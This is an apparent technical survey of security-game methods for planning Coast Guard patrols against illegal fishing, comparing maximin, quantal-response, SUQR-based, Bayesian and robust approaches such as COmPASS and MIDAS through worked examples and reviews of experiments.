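Under the monotonic maximin patrol, targets 2 and 3 are equally attractive and target 1 is much less so. The attacker must therefore hit target 2 as often as target 3. The defender gains 1.5 from an average attack on target 2, which offsets part of the 8.8 lost on target 3. But this holds only if the two targets are exactly tied. If the attacker finds target 3 slightly more attractive than the defender thought, he may attack it every time, in which case the defender loses 8.8 on average instead of 3.65.

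Jiang and colleagues tested monotonic maximin in simulated games with random errors added to the attacker's payoffs. Its lead over the other designs was smaller with small errors and no longer significant with larger ones. Payoffs are probably much less certain in the Gulf, where outsiders don't know who pays for a lost boat.

A fisher who follows subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) can also break the assumption. In the zero-sum two-ground example, SUQR predicts that most trips go to B even when coverage makes A worth more. SUQR fits real players' choices much better than QR does, so they may well break the assumption often.

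The computation is slow because the fisher's ranking of the grounds depends on the patrol. For any fixed ranking, finding the best patrol is a linear program, which is easy to solve, but n grounds can be ranked in n! ways, or about 3.6 million for ten grounds. Jiang and colleagues combined all the rankings into one mixed-integer program, which still took 446 seconds for ten targets, compared with 0.1 seconds for MATCH. The 625 cells in the Gulf are far too many for this method.

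A version that needs less computation assumes only that the fisher picks his best ground at least as often as any other. It solves one linear program per ground, which took about 1.8 seconds for 70 targets. Applying the assumption to the two best grounds brings the patrol closer to full monotonic maximin, but the computation took about 100 seconds for 70 targets. With 625 cells, that version would need about 390,000 linear programs.

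Jiang and colleagues compared the designs only in simulation. With six targets, three guards and unrelated payoffs for the two sides, the defender averaged 0.37 with monotonic maximin, 0.10 with the best QR-based patrol and 0.01 with MATCH. Monotonic maximin was bound to come first because the simulated attacker was always the worst one for the defender that the assumption allows. The comparison therefore shows only the size of the gain, and gives little evidence of how the patrol would do against people.

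### Patrols built on a model

The main alternative to these designs is to predict the fisher's choices and plan the best patrol for them. BRQR, short for Best Response to Quantal Response, does this with QR. It chooses coverage to maximise

Σₜ qₜ(x)·Uᵈₜ(x)

where qₜ(x) is the predicted probability of a trip to ground t. SU-BRQR is the same method with SUQR in place of QR. The sum can have many local peaks because coverage affects both the fisher's choice and the defender's payoff. Yang and colleagues therefore start a search from many random patrols and keep the best result, which may not be the best possible.

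The table compares the patrols in the turtle example. The last column assumes a SUQR fisher with the weights that Nguyen and colleagues fitted to online players facing eight gates, so SU-BRQR necessarily does best in that column.

| Patrol | Coverage on A | Coverage on B | Loss on a trip to A | Loss on a trip to B | Average loss, SUQR fisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best against a rational fisher | 0.59 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 15.4 | 13.6 |
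| COBRA, ε = 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| COBRA, ε = 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| SU-BRQR | 0.36 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Maximin and monotonic maximin | 0.175 | 0.625 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The defender does only 0.2 worse per trip with MATCH than with SU-BRQR, even though MATCH doesn't use the weights. In this example, assuming that fishers are perfectly rational hurts the defender far more than choosing the worse of these two methods.

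### The contest with human players

Yang and colleagues found that QR-based patrols earned the defender significantly more than COBRA. Pita and colleagues later compared MATCH with BRQR by having 363 people play 8,823 games with eight gates and three guards. The games used 104 payoff structures, including four from earlier work and 100 that the team chose to cover the full range of differences between the two patrols. MATCH did significantly better in 44 structures and BRQR in six, with no significant difference in the other 54.

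BRQR lost partly because QR predicted the players' choices badly. A chi-squared test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 new structures. In the other 17, where the predictions fitted, BRQR won three, MATCH won two and the rest were draws.

BRQR might also have done badly because its value of λ was wrong. To check this, Pita and colleagues took 15 structures that MATCH had won and fitted λ separately to each, using the choices people had already made in it. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still won eight of the 15 new comparisons and drew the other seven, and the test rejected QR's predictions in all 15. Refitting λ gave BRQR an advantage it would rarely have in practice, since an agency would seldom have data from exactly the game it was about to play. BRQR's poor results therefore seem to be due mostly to the QR formula itself.

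Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with SU-BRQR. Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games in all. They chose 22 payoff structures for which the competing patrols differed. In the games with eight gates, at least 45 online players faced each patrol. SU-BRQR did significantly better than MATCH in 13 structures and worse in one. SU-BRQR and BRQR differ only in their model of the attacker, so the better model is the most likely reason for the reversal.

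The team also tried three ways to improve MATCH. SU-MATCH measures the attacker's loss with SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected value. MATCHBeta tries 100 values of β between 0 and 5 and keeps the one that does best against a simulated SUQR attacker. SU-MATCHBeta combines the two changes. The table shows the number of payoff structures with each result, where a draw means no statistically significant difference.

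| Opponent of SU-BRQR | Players | SU-BRQR won | Draw | SU-BRQR lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATCH | Online, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SU-MATCH | Online, 8 gates | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCHBeta | Online, 8 gates | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| SU-MATCHBeta | Online, 8 gates | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| MATCH | Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| MATCH | Online, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| MATCH | Online, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

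All three improved versions beat the original MATCH more often than they lost to it, with SU-MATCH winning on 11 structures and losing on three. But they all rely on SUQR, so they no longer avoid a behaviour model. The close result against SU-MATCHBeta suggests that once both approaches have a good model, it matters less whether the patrol fully exploits the model's predictions or uses them to limit losses.

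SU-BRQR's lead over MATCH was smaller when its weights came from a different group or game. Against the 27 Israeli intelligence experts, SU-BRQR used weights fitted to online players and had a higher average than MATCH in only 11 of the 22 structures, although more of the significant differences were in its favour. With fewer players, significant differences were also harder to find. SU-BRQR's average was higher than that of DOBSS in all 22 structures, and significantly higher in 19, so even these experts were far from perfectly rational.

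In the game with 24 gates and nine guards, SU-BRQR first used weights from the eight-gate game and had the higher average in 14 structures. After the team refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger game, SU-BRQR had the higher average in 18. A few hundred choices were enough to make a clear difference, but the players had made them in the same game, where they could see the exact coverage.

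The contest shows that a roughly accurate behaviour model is worth having, and that MATCH is a sensible choice when the only available model is as poor as QR was here. It does not test a mixed population whose weights are unknown, which is what an agency faces at sea. Nguyen and colleagues used one set of weights for everyone and scored each patrol by its average result over all players. A patrol could therefore win while doing badly against a minority of players, and in a fishery that minority might be the crews who make most of the trips.

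## Patrols against fishers who differ from one another

One crew may head for the richest snapper ground and accept the risk of losing the boat, while another stays wherever patrols are rare, so a single set of SUQR weights would describe neither crew. In *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014) fitted separate weights to each of about 760 people who had played 25 to 30 online security games. In cross-validation, the model gave players' choices about 1.7 times as much probability, on average, with individual weights as with one set of weights for everyone.

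In the two-ground example, a zero-sum game with total coverage of 0.8, fishers can respond differently to the same patrol. A wary fisher has weights (−9.85, 0.37, 0.15). A bold fisher has weights (−2, 0.37, 0.15), so he gives coverage only about a fifth as much weight. With coverage of 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, the wary fisher makes 11 per cent of his trips to A and the bold one 74 per cent.

The patrol designed for the wary fisher, 0.56 on A and 0.24 on B, cut the defender's loss from 2 to 1.93 a trip. Against the bold fisher, the same patrol leaves the defender losing about 2.26, because he makes 77 per cent of his trips to A, where coverage has fallen. The best patrol against him puts all 0.8 on A and reduces the loss to 1.31 a trip. But the wary fisher would respond to that patrol by going to B almost every time, and the defender would lose 2.99. An agency that faces both fishers has to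 decide how to balance its losses to each.

### Averaging over the population

Yang and colleagues' answer, called Bayesian SUQR, is to average. Write F(x, w) for the defender's expected utility when a fisher of type w responds to patrol x:

F(x, w) = Σₜ qₜ(w, x)·Uᵈₜ(x)

If f(w) describes how common each type is, the agency chooses the patrol that solves

max over x of ∫ F(x, w)·f(w) dw

If wary fishers make half of all trips and bold fishers make the other half, the best patrol is about 0.65 on A and 0.15 on B. It loses 2.22 per trip to the wary fishers and 1.72 to the bold ones, or 1.97 on average.

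The agency first has to learn f. Yang and colleagues assume that the three weights follow a normal distribution, because histograms of the laboratory players' weights looked roughly bell-shaped. The agency then only has to estimate three means, three variances and three covariances. Some of the spread in those histograms must be noise, though, because 25 to 30 choices are too few to estimate three weights very precisely.

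The tails of a normal distribution also include some fishers who behave oddly. For their own simulations, Fang and colleagues drew attackers from a normal distribution in which the coverage weight had a mean of −17.81 and a variance of 209.48. About 11 per cent of these attackers have a positive coverage weight, so they seek out patrols, and about 13 per cent have a negative reward weight, so they prefer poor targets to rich ones.

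Yang and colleagues designed the method for PAWS, a patrol planner for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, where rangers collect two kinds of data. Most are anonymous: a ranger finds a snare and has no idea who set it. Occasionally rangers catch a poacher who confesses where he put his snares, which gives several choices by one person. Their learning program, PAWS-Learn, uses both:

1. It fits weights to each captured poacher and computes the mean and covariance of these weights.
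2. It draws a sample of types from the resulting normal distribution and gives each a probability.
3. It adjusts those probabilities, within set limits, until the predicted share of snares in each cell is as close as possible to the share that rangers found.

The rangers start with a maximin patrol and compute a new one after each round. In simulations with 20 targets and five patrol resources, each round produced 50 anonymous crimes and three captures. Over 20 rounds, PAWS-Learn gave the defender higher utility than learning from only the anonymous crimes or only the captures, and all three methods beat the maximin patrol. PAWS-Learn also came very close to the best possible result in a simulation of a 64-square-kilometre part of the park.

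The simulated poachers' weights came from the normal distribution that Yang and colleagues had fitted to the laboratory players, so these results show that the program can learn a normally distributed population. They don't show whether it can learn other populations, such as one split into a wary group and a bold group with few people in between. PAWS-Learn also assumes that the snares rangers find are spread in about the same way as the snares poachers set. A similar assumption would be risky in the Gulf, where the Coast Guard once estimated that it detected a tenth of incursions.

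A fishery may also produce too little data. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) shows that the number of observed choices that is enough to learn a single SUQR response function reliably grows as T log T, where T is the number of targets. That number is about 240 times as large for the 625 cells that Haskell and colleagues used in the Gulf as it is for eight gates, and learning how a whole population varies is harder still.

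### Planning for the worst type

COmPASS, the system that Haskell and colleagues built for the Coast Guard, does not use a distribution over types. They say the Gulf data were too sparse to support any particular distribution. Improving a poor first guess by Bayesian updating would take a lot of data, and the patrols would be unreliable while the agency collected it. They also say the averaging problem is slow to solve.

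Instead, they choose an uncertainty set Ω, the set of fisher types against which the patrol is to be safe, and solve

max over x of min over w in Ω of F(x, w)

This is a maximin over types. It guards only against fishers who follow SUQR with weights in the set, whereas the maximin patrols described earlier guard against anything a fisher might do. If the set is small, the agency can still take advantage of fishers' predictable mistakes.

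When the set includes both the wary and the bold fisher, patrollers have nothing left to exploit. The best patrol is 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, the same as for a perfectly rational fisher, and it loses 2 per trip against either fisher.

| Patrol | Coverage on A | Coverage on B | Loss, wary fisher | Loss, bold fisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best against the wary fisher | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.93 | 2.26 |
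| Maximin over both types | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best average, equal numbers of each | 0.65 | 0.15 | 2.22 | 1.72 |
| Best against the bold fisher | 0.80 | 0 | 2.99 | 1.31 |

Moving a little coverage, h, from A to B in the safe patrol of 0.6 and 0.2 raises the loss on a trip to A by 10h and lowers the loss on a trip to B by 5h. This lowers the average loss only if the fisher makes fewer than a third of his trips to A, as the wary fisher does but the bold one does not. Moving coverage from B to A lowers the average loss only if he makes more than a third of his trips to A. So if the set contains one fisher of each kind, any change from the safe patrol raises the average loss from one of them. With the other two weights unchanged, a fisher with a coverage weight of about −6.4 makes a third of his trips to A.

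A wide uncertainty set can therefore cancel the benefit of modelling behaviour. Adding a type to the set can never improve the best worst-case result, and in simulations by Brown and colleagues, that result mostly got worse as the number of types rose from 10 to 80. In a zero-sum game, the best worst-case result cannot fall below the value of the plain maximin patrol, because that patrol is always available and guarantees its value against every type. In the two-ground example, two types are enough to reduce the result to that value.

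Planning for a single average fisher does not solve the problem either. Brown and colleagues averaged the weights they had learned from Coast Guard data for all the types in their set, then computed the best patrol against the resulting fisher. Its worst-case result was lower than those of both robust patrols they tried, whatever the number of types. This is unsurprising, since the average fisher may not resemble any real one and the patrol is not designed for the extreme types that determine the worst-case result.

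### How the two objectives are related

Brown and colleagues prove that the Bayesian value is never below the maximin value. Let Λ be any prior, meaning any way of assigning probabilities to the types in the set. Then

max over x of min over w of F(x, w) ≤ max over x of Σ Λ(w)·F(x, w)

where the sum runs over the types. For any given patrol, the average result over the types cannot be lower than the result against the worst of them. The best average therefore cannot be lower than the best worst case.

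Their proof arrives at this through Lagrangian duality, a standard way to turn a maximisation with constraints into a related minimisation. They rewrite the maximin problem with an extra variable s, the guaranteed payoff:

maximise s, subject to s ≤ F(x, w) for every w in Ω

Each constraint has a multiplier, and the multipliers are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a prior. The dual problem is to find the prior with the lowest Bayesian value. This prior is the worst one for the defender, although Brown and colleagues describe the problem as a search for the "best" prior.

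In the two-ground example, the maximin value is −2. The Bayesian value is −1.93 if all fishers are wary, −1.97 if half are, and −1.31 if none are. It is lowest when about 65 per cent are wary, where it equals −2, so the bound is exact. In larger games a gap may remain, because F is not concave in the patrol.

An agency can use the bound to check a computed patrol. If the patrol's worst-case result is close to the Bayesian value under some prior, no other patrol can improve the worst case by much, provided the solver found the true maximum for that prior. The agency gets the Bayesian value only if its prior is right, so the bound does not mean that averaging gives better patrols. The patrol computed for equal numbers of wary and bold fishers has an expected loss of 1.97 a trip if that mix is correct. If 90 per cent of the fishers are wary, the expected loss is about 2.17, which is worse than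 the safe patrol's.

There are also objectives between the two. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who care about risk, using a measure called entropic utility. Sinha applies it to uncertain environmental conditions, but it works just as well for uncertain types, where it becomes

−(1/θ)·log Σ Λ(w)·exp(−θ·F(x, w))

When θ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As θ grows, bad outcomes count for more, until only the worst one matters. Equivalently, an opponent may replace the agency's prior with a worse one but incurs a penalty for moving away from the original, and this penalty shrinks as θ grows. With equal numbers of wary and bold fishers and θ = 1, the best coverage on A is about 0.62, between the 0.60 of the maximin patrol and the 0.65 of the Bayesian one. The agency has to choose θ itself, and the data don't determine how cautious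 it should be.

### COmPASS, round by round

COmPASS keeps the worst-case objective and uses data to determine which types belong in the set. The fish densities in its payoffs come from US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration maps. The fisher's reward falls with distance from the Mexican border. Because the game is zero-sum, the defender's loss falls too, so a snapper taken far from the border counts as a smaller loss to the defender than one taken near it.

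The patrol is a list of coverages that add up to the available boat hours, with no cell above 1. Each round has four steps.

1. COmPASS solves the maximin problem for the current uncertainty set. The first set can come from expert judgement or laboratory experiments.
2. The Coast Guard patrols with the resulting coverage and records the cell of each incursion it notices.
3. For each incursion, COmPASS finds the weights that make a trip to that cell most probable, given the coverage during that round. Every incursion thus gets its own fisher type.
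4. It takes the types from the most recent incursions, finds their convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all), and keeps only the types at its corners. These form the uncertainty set for the next round.

Haskell and colleagues fit a separate type to each incursion because they could not tell which incursions were by the same crew. Researchers may now be able to tell this for crews the Coast Guard catches, since States Newsroom was able to report how many times a captain had been arrested before. Such arrest records would be somewhat like the confessions in Uganda, but they would show only where the captain was caught.

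The user chooses how many recent incursions to keep. Keeping more of them widens the set and makes the patrol more cautious. With fewer, the patrol can follow recent changes in behaviour and the set doesn't grow forever, but the data may leave out a kind of crew that has stayed away for a few months.

Keeping only the corners makes the problem smaller, but it can leave out the most damaging type. Suppose three grounds have rewards of 1, 6 and 8, coverages of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and a penalty of −2 each. The defender then loses 1 on a trip to the first ground, 4.4 on a trip to the second and 0 on a trip to the third. A very cautious fisher, with weights of −40 on coverage and 0.3 on reward, nearly always goes to the first ground, and a very greedy one, with weights of −1 and 3, nearly always goes to the third. But a fisher with weights halfway between theirs makes 98 per cent of his trips to the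 second, where the loss is greatest. If COmPASS fitted all three types to real incursions, it would drop the halfway one.

This can happen with 625 cells but not with two grounds, where the defender's result depends only on the share of trips to A, which is always highest and lowest at corners of the set. Haskell and colleagues mention many other ways to construct the set. A simple one would be to keep every recent type, though each patrol would then take longer to compute.

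Step 1 is also difficult because the objective has many local peaks and the worst type can switch abruptly as the patrol changes. Haskell and colleagues smooth out the switches by maximising the guaranteed payoff s under one constraint per type. They solve the problem with a general-purpose solver in MATLAB, which may stop at a local peak. COmPASS also computes coverage as if the agency could spread it freely over the sea, then converts it into actual patrols. MIDAS, the later program by Brown and colleagues, includes the limits on real patrols in the calculation.

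### The simulated test in the Gulf

Haskell and colleagues tested COmPASS on the 625-cell part of the Gulf, using real fish data and Coast Guard records of incursions that they had altered for security reasons. Each round represented three months and had about 30 observed incursions. They tried 10, 30 and 50 boat hours, which gave average coverage of 1.6, 4.8 and 8 per cent.

COmPASS scored higher than two alternatives at all three levels of effort. The plain maximin patrol, which uses no behaviour model and never changes, came second. The best patrol against a single SUQR type, with the weights that Nguyen and colleagues had fitted to online players, scored lowest. The COmPASS coverage maps also changed visibly between the first round and the seventh.

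The score summed the defender's expected utility against the worst fisher type in each round. COmPASS maximises almost exactly this quantity, so the test favoured it. The score also disadvantages the fixed SUQR patrol. In the two-ground example, the patrol tuned to the wary fisher has a worst case of 2.26, compared with 2 for the plain maximin patrol, although the tuned patrol does better if every fisher is wary. Scoring the average result over all crews might have ranked the three differently.

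The lead over plain maximin is more informative, because COmPASS could not have improved on the plain maximin patrol if the fitted types had been as varied in their effects as the wary and bold fishers. The types fitted to the Gulf data evidently had enough in common for a robust patrol to exploit. The test does not show whether real crews share those habits, because its crews were simulated SUQR types and the types came from single incursions.

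Haskell and colleagues also ran COmPASS with and without distance in the payoffs. Because the scores differed, they conclude that distance is important to include. This is plausible because fuel is a cost to a small boat, but the difference in scores doesn't show it. Changing the payoffs changes the score even if the patrol stays the same.

### Fitting a type to a single trip

Fang and colleagues object to the third step of COmPASS. Maximum likelihood works well when many choices determine one set of weights, but it can give absurd results with a single choice. In their example, one guard protects two equally attractive targets, with coverage slightly above a half at the first and slightly below a half at the second. An attacker with weights (−1, 0, 0) mildly dislikes patrols, so he picks each target with a probability of about a half.

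The fisher's true coverage weight is −1. If his one observed trip is to the first target, which is better guarded, the fitted weight is plus infinity, because someone who always goes to the better-guarded target would best explain that trip. If the trip is to the second target, the fitted weight is minus infinity.

The error can lead to large losses. In the example, the defender loses 1 from an undisturbed attack on the first target and a very large amount from one on the second. A defender who believes that the attacker strongly prefers patrolled targets would always guard the first target and expect to catch him every time. The real attacker would go to the unguarded second target about 73 per cent of the time.

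Fitting SUQR to a single trip by maximum likelihood can give infinite or finite weights, depending on the cell chosen. The predicted average coverage and reward must match those of the observed trips, in this case just one. If the chosen cell has an extreme combination of coverage and reward, the model can match it only by predicting that cell with certainty, which takes infinite weights. This is true of every trip when there are only two grounds. In a grid of 625 cells, most are somewhere in the middle and give finite weights, though not necessarily sensible ones. For example, a trip to a cell with exactly average coverage and reward gives weights of zero, so the model predicts that the crew picks cells at random, even if they chose that cell with great care.

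COmPASS then keeps the corners of the hull, so the most extreme of these estimates determine the patrol. It restricts the weights to a set of plausible types, which keeps them finite. But a trip that would have given an infinite weight instead gives one at the boundary of that set, and the analyst chooses the boundary. In the two-ground example with wide boundaries, one trip to each ground is enough to produce a fisher who always goes to A and another who always goes to B. The robust patrol is then 0.6 and 0.2 again.

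The same bad estimates can therefore lead to different mistakes. A defender who plans for one extreme type, or for an average dominated by such types, can leave a valuable target open, while one who plans for the worst of several extreme types is more likely to patrol too cautiously.

### Updating a list of candidate types

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues start with a list of candidate types, w₁ to w_S, and a prior probability p(s) for each. When someone attacks target i, they use Bayes' rule to work out how probable it is that the attacker was of type s:

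pᵢ(s) = p(s)·qᵢ(wₛ) / Σᵣ p(r)·qᵢ(wᵣ)

Here qᵢ(wₛ) is the SUQR probability that a fisher of type s goes to target i, given his beliefs about coverage. At the end of the round, the average of these probabilities over all the attacks becomes the prior for the next round.

Suppose the list contains only the wary fisher and the bold one, with equal probabilities, and coverage is 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B. After a trip to A, the probability that the fisher was wary is 13 per cent. After a trip to B, it is 77 per cent. Inference from a single trip cannot yield an extreme type, because it is limited to the types on the list.

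The method also updates its estimate slowly. If every fisher is in fact wary, 11 per cent of trips go to A and 89 per cent to B, and the estimated share of wary fishers rises from 50 to about 70 per cent after one round. Recording more trips in that round would not raise it further, because the method treats each trip as evidence about one fisher and then averages the results. After a second round with the same patrol, the estimate is about 82 per cent. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that treating each trip separately is a simplification. A rigorous calculation would consider every way of matching anonymous trips to individual fishers, and the number of ways grows exponentially.

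The method was tested on 32 simulated games with ten targets, four guards and 100 attackers, over 100 rounds. The defender did significantly better with updating than with single-trip maximum likelihood, and nearly as well as if she had known every attacker's weights. Updating was also much faster, because maximum likelihood requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each target in every round.

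The results held when the prior was somewhat wrong. In one version, Fang and colleagues shifted the mean of each weight by up to 5, which is moderate relative to the coverage weight's true mean of −17.81 but potentially huge relative to the reward weight's true mean of 0.72.

These conditions were much easier than those in the Gulf. The 100 attackers each struck once a day, making 3,000 attacks per 30-day round, while the COmPASS test had about 30 observed incursions a quarter. The maximum-likelihood method in the comparison also used its types to plan for the average attacker, so the experiment does not show how much the extreme types hurt a worst-case planner like COmPASS. Bayesian updating also needs a prior, which Haskell and colleagues had avoided because they saw no sound basis for one. A compromise would be to use updating only to discard types that the data make very improbable, and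 to plan for the worst of the rest.

### Both approaches against people

Kar and colleagues tested both approaches on human players in a repeated poaching game. Each player made one choice in the first round, which gave between 42 and 49 choices to learn from, close to a quarter's observations in the COmPASS test. The Bayesian and robust versions of SUQR both fitted a separate type to each attack and included the curve that distorts probabilities.

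Over all five rounds, the Bayesian version did worst of all the models in both park layouts where Kar and colleagues tested it. After heavy losses in the second round, the robust version beat plain maximin in the fourth and fifth rounds, but only in the layout with most animals near the centre. It did not make up its losses in either layout within the five rounds. Plain SUQR with the same probability curve and one set of weights for everyone did recover its losses in the central layout. Kar and colleagues were surprised that a model designed for one-off games outperformed two designed for repeated games.

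The players surely differed from one another, as those in other experiments did, so the fitting is probably at fault. When a single set of weights is fitted to 40-odd choices, the errors partly cancel out. Fitting a separate type to each choice treats every accidental choice as a new kind of poacher, which the Bayesian version then includes in its average and the robust version guards against. Kar and colleagues did not test a version that groups players into a few types and fits each type to many choices, which would keep some of the variety without relying on single choices. To build one for the Gulf, the Coast Guard would need to know which incursions were by the same crew.

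## Computing a patrol against many types of fisher

Once an agency has chosen a list of fisher types, it has to find the patrol with the best worst-case payoff over that list. This is harder when the fishers make mistakes. In a zero-sum game against a perfectly rational fisher, the defender maximises a guaranteed payoff s, subject to s ≤ Uᵈₜ at every ground t. Each Uᵈₜ is linear in that ground's coverage, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly even for thousands of grounds.

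A fisher who follows SUQR spreads his trips over all the grounds, and the defender's expected utility against him becomes a ratio of two sums:

F(x, w) = N(x, w) / D(x, w)

N(x, w) = Σₜ Uᵈₜ(xₜ)·cₜ·exp(w1·xₜ)

D(x, w) = Σₜ cₜ·exp(w1·xₜ)

Here cₜ = exp(w2·Rₜ + w3·Pₜ) is the part of a ground's appeal that patrols cannot change. Because D includes every ground, extra coverage at one ground changes the share of trips to each of the others.

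This ratio is not concave, so extra coverage does not always bring diminishing returns. In the two-ground example, the wary fisher has weights (−9.85, 0.37, 0.15). For this fisher, moving 0.1 of coverage from B to A lowers the defender's loss by 1.00 a trip if A had none before, but by 1.39 if A already had 0.4. In the second case, the extra coverage also drives many of the fisher's trips to B, where the defender loses less.

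### Where a local solver can stop

COmPASS uses MATLAB's fmincon solver, which improves a patrol in small steps until no small step helps. When the objective function is not concave, fmincon can stop at a local maximum, a patrol that is better than similar patrols but worse than some quite different one.

Types with a positive coverage weight can produce false peaks even with two grounds, and fitting SUQR to a single trip can produce such types. Suppose the fisher's weights are (2, 0.37, 0.15), so that patrols attract him. The defender loses 4.06 a trip if she puts all 0.8 of the coverage on B, but only 0.09 if she puts it all on A. If a solver starts with 0.1 on A and 0.7 on B, however, adding a little coverage to A increases her loss, because it draws the fisher to a ground that is still mostly unguarded. The solver therefore moves the rest to B and stops there.

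False peaks may be uncommon in small games with one type. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) planned decoys for small computer networks against an attacker who follows quantal response (QR). They ran a local solver from 50 random starting points, and 49 or 50 of the runs converged each time. The occasional bad run ended a few hundredths of a point below the best result. But a fishery has hundreds of grounds, and each extra type adds another ratio with its own numerator and denominator. Brown and colleagues note that the general class of problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best answer and stays fast as the problem grows.

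### Guessing the guarantee and testing it

MIDAS (MaxImin Defense Against SUQR) starts with a trial value r for the guaranteed utility, tests whether any patrol achieves it against every type, and adjusts r, which avoids maximising the ratios directly. The idea comes from PASAQ, an earlier program for a single QR attacker. *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) presented PASAQ for airport and port security. PROTECT, the Coast Guard's system for the port of Boston, also used PASAQ.

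A patrol guarantees r if N/D ≥ r for every type. D is always positive, so both sides can be multiplied by it, which gives

r·D(x, w) − N(x, w) ≤ 0 for every type w.

Written out in full, the left side is

Σₜ cₜ·exp(w1·xₜ)·(r − Uᵈₜ(xₜ))

Each term is the amount by which the defender's result at a ground falls short of r, weighted by how much the ground appeals to the fisher. The term is negative where the defender does better than r. A patrol passes the test if the terms sum to zero or less. The rearrangement helps because each term now depends on the coverage of only one ground.

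The guesses follow a binary search, which halves the range of possible answers each time. In the two-ground example with the wary fisher and the bold one, an even split of coverage loses 3.59 against either type, so the best guarantee is at least −3.59. It cannot be above 2, the value of a capture. The first guess is the midpoint, −0.80, and no patrol achieves it. The next is −2.19, which the patrol with 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B achieves. Then −1.50 and −1.84 fail and −2.02 succeeds. After ten guesses the upper and lower limits are less than 0.01 apart, on either side of the true answer of −2. Each further guess halves the gap again, so a more precise answer takes only a few more guesses.

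The method extends easily from one type to many because a worst-case guarantee compares every ratio with the same r. If the defender instead maximised an average over types, the objective would be a sum of ratios with different denominators, and no single inequality of this kind could test a guess at the sum. Pham, Duong and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Approaches for Binary-Continuous Sum-of-ratios Optimization*, point out that a shop faces the same difficulty when choosing which products to stock. The shop's problem is easy in simple cases with one type of customer, but NP-complete with two. This is a good reason to believe Haskell and colleagues' complaint that averaging over types was slow to compute. Pham, Duong and colleagues propose a method for sums of ratios and name security games as an application, though they test it on shop locations, product ranges and prices.

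### An exact method for one type

The function in the test, r·D − N, still contains exponentials and is not convex in the coverage. Yang and colleagues' first solution, GOSAQ, uses a change of variable, which for a single SUQR type amounts to replacing each coverage xₜ with yₜ = exp(w1·xₜ). If w1 is negative and the defender can divide her effort freely among the grounds, the function becomes convex in y, and a local solver will find the global minimum.

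This also means that the ratio in the original problem, with one ordinary fisher, has no false peaks, even though it is not concave. If any patrol does better than the current one, a small step towards it in y is already an improvement. A careful local solver should therefore find the best patrol.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the local solver did not reliably find the best solution. They compared GOSAQ and PASAQ with BRQR, an older program that runs fmincon from many random starts, on 50 random games for each setting. BRQR's results got worse quickly as the number of targets rose from 50 to 1,000, and increasing the starts from 20 to 100 barely helped. They treat these results as local optima, but the games had only one attacker type and no limits on how guards could be assigned, so fmincon probably stopped before it reached a peak. COmPASS used the same routine on 625 fishing grounds,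 so it could have stopped early as well as settled on false peaks.

The change of variable fails when fisher types have different coverage weights, because each weight needs its own y, and a test that is convex in one y may not be convex in another. It also fails when patrols must follow feasible routes, because constraints that are linear in x become nonlinear in y.

GOSAQ can still help check a patrol, because it computes the Bayesian upper bound for a prior that puts all its weight on one type. In the two-ground example, the wary fisher alone gives a bound of −1.93, so the robust patrol, which loses 2, is within 0.07 of the best possible guarantee. The Coast Guard could run the same check on any patrol from COmPASS, separately for each type with a negative coverage weight.

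### Replacing the curves with straight lines

PASAQ approximates the exponentials, and MIDAS does the same for each type. It divides the coverage range from 0 to 1 into K equal segments and replaces the curve in each segment with a straight line between the curve's values at the two ends. Each ground needs two approximations per type, one for cₜ·exp(w1·x) and one for x times that function, because Uᵈₜ also contains x.

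The coverage of a ground is then a sum of K pieces, xₜ = xₜ₁ + … + xₜₖ, each between 0 and 1/K. If γₜₖ and μₜₖ are the slopes of the two approximations in segment k, the test function for type w becomes

L(x, w) = Σₜ (r − Pᵈₜ)·(cₜ + Σₖ γₜₖ·xₜₖ) − Σₜ (Rᵈₜ − Pᵈₜ)·Σₖ μₜₖ·xₜₖ

This is linear in the pieces, but the pieces must fill in order. With five segments, coverage of 0.5 means the first two are full, the third is half full and the last two are empty. Without an ordering constraint, the software might skip a segment with an unfavourable slope and fill a later one, which would not correspond to any real level of coverage.

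To prevent this, the program has a binary variable zₜₖ for every segment of each ground except the last. This variable can be 1 only if its segment is full, and the next segment can receive coverage only if the variable is 1. In a five-segment example from Yang's *Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2014), coverage lies between 0.6 and 0.8 if the first three z's are 1 and the fourth is 0.

For each guess r, MIDAS then solves this program:

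minimise ξ, subject to

- ξ ≥ L(x, w) for every type w
- 0 ≤ xₜₖ ≤ 1/K for every ground and segment
- zₜₖ/K ≤ xₜₖ and xₜ,ₖ₊₁ ≤ zₜₖ, with zₜₖ equal to 0 or 1, for k = 1 to K − 1
- x is the coverage produced by some mixture of possible patrol routes

If the smallest possible ξ is zero or less, then r is achievable under the approximation. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program, because all the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial software can find its global optimum. The last line involves a great many possible routes, which MIDAS generates as needed.

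Binary variables usually make such a program slow to solve, because in the worst case the software has to try a large share of their combinations. MIDAS needs K − 1 binary variables for each ground, or 64 × 4 = 256 for 64 grounds and five segments.

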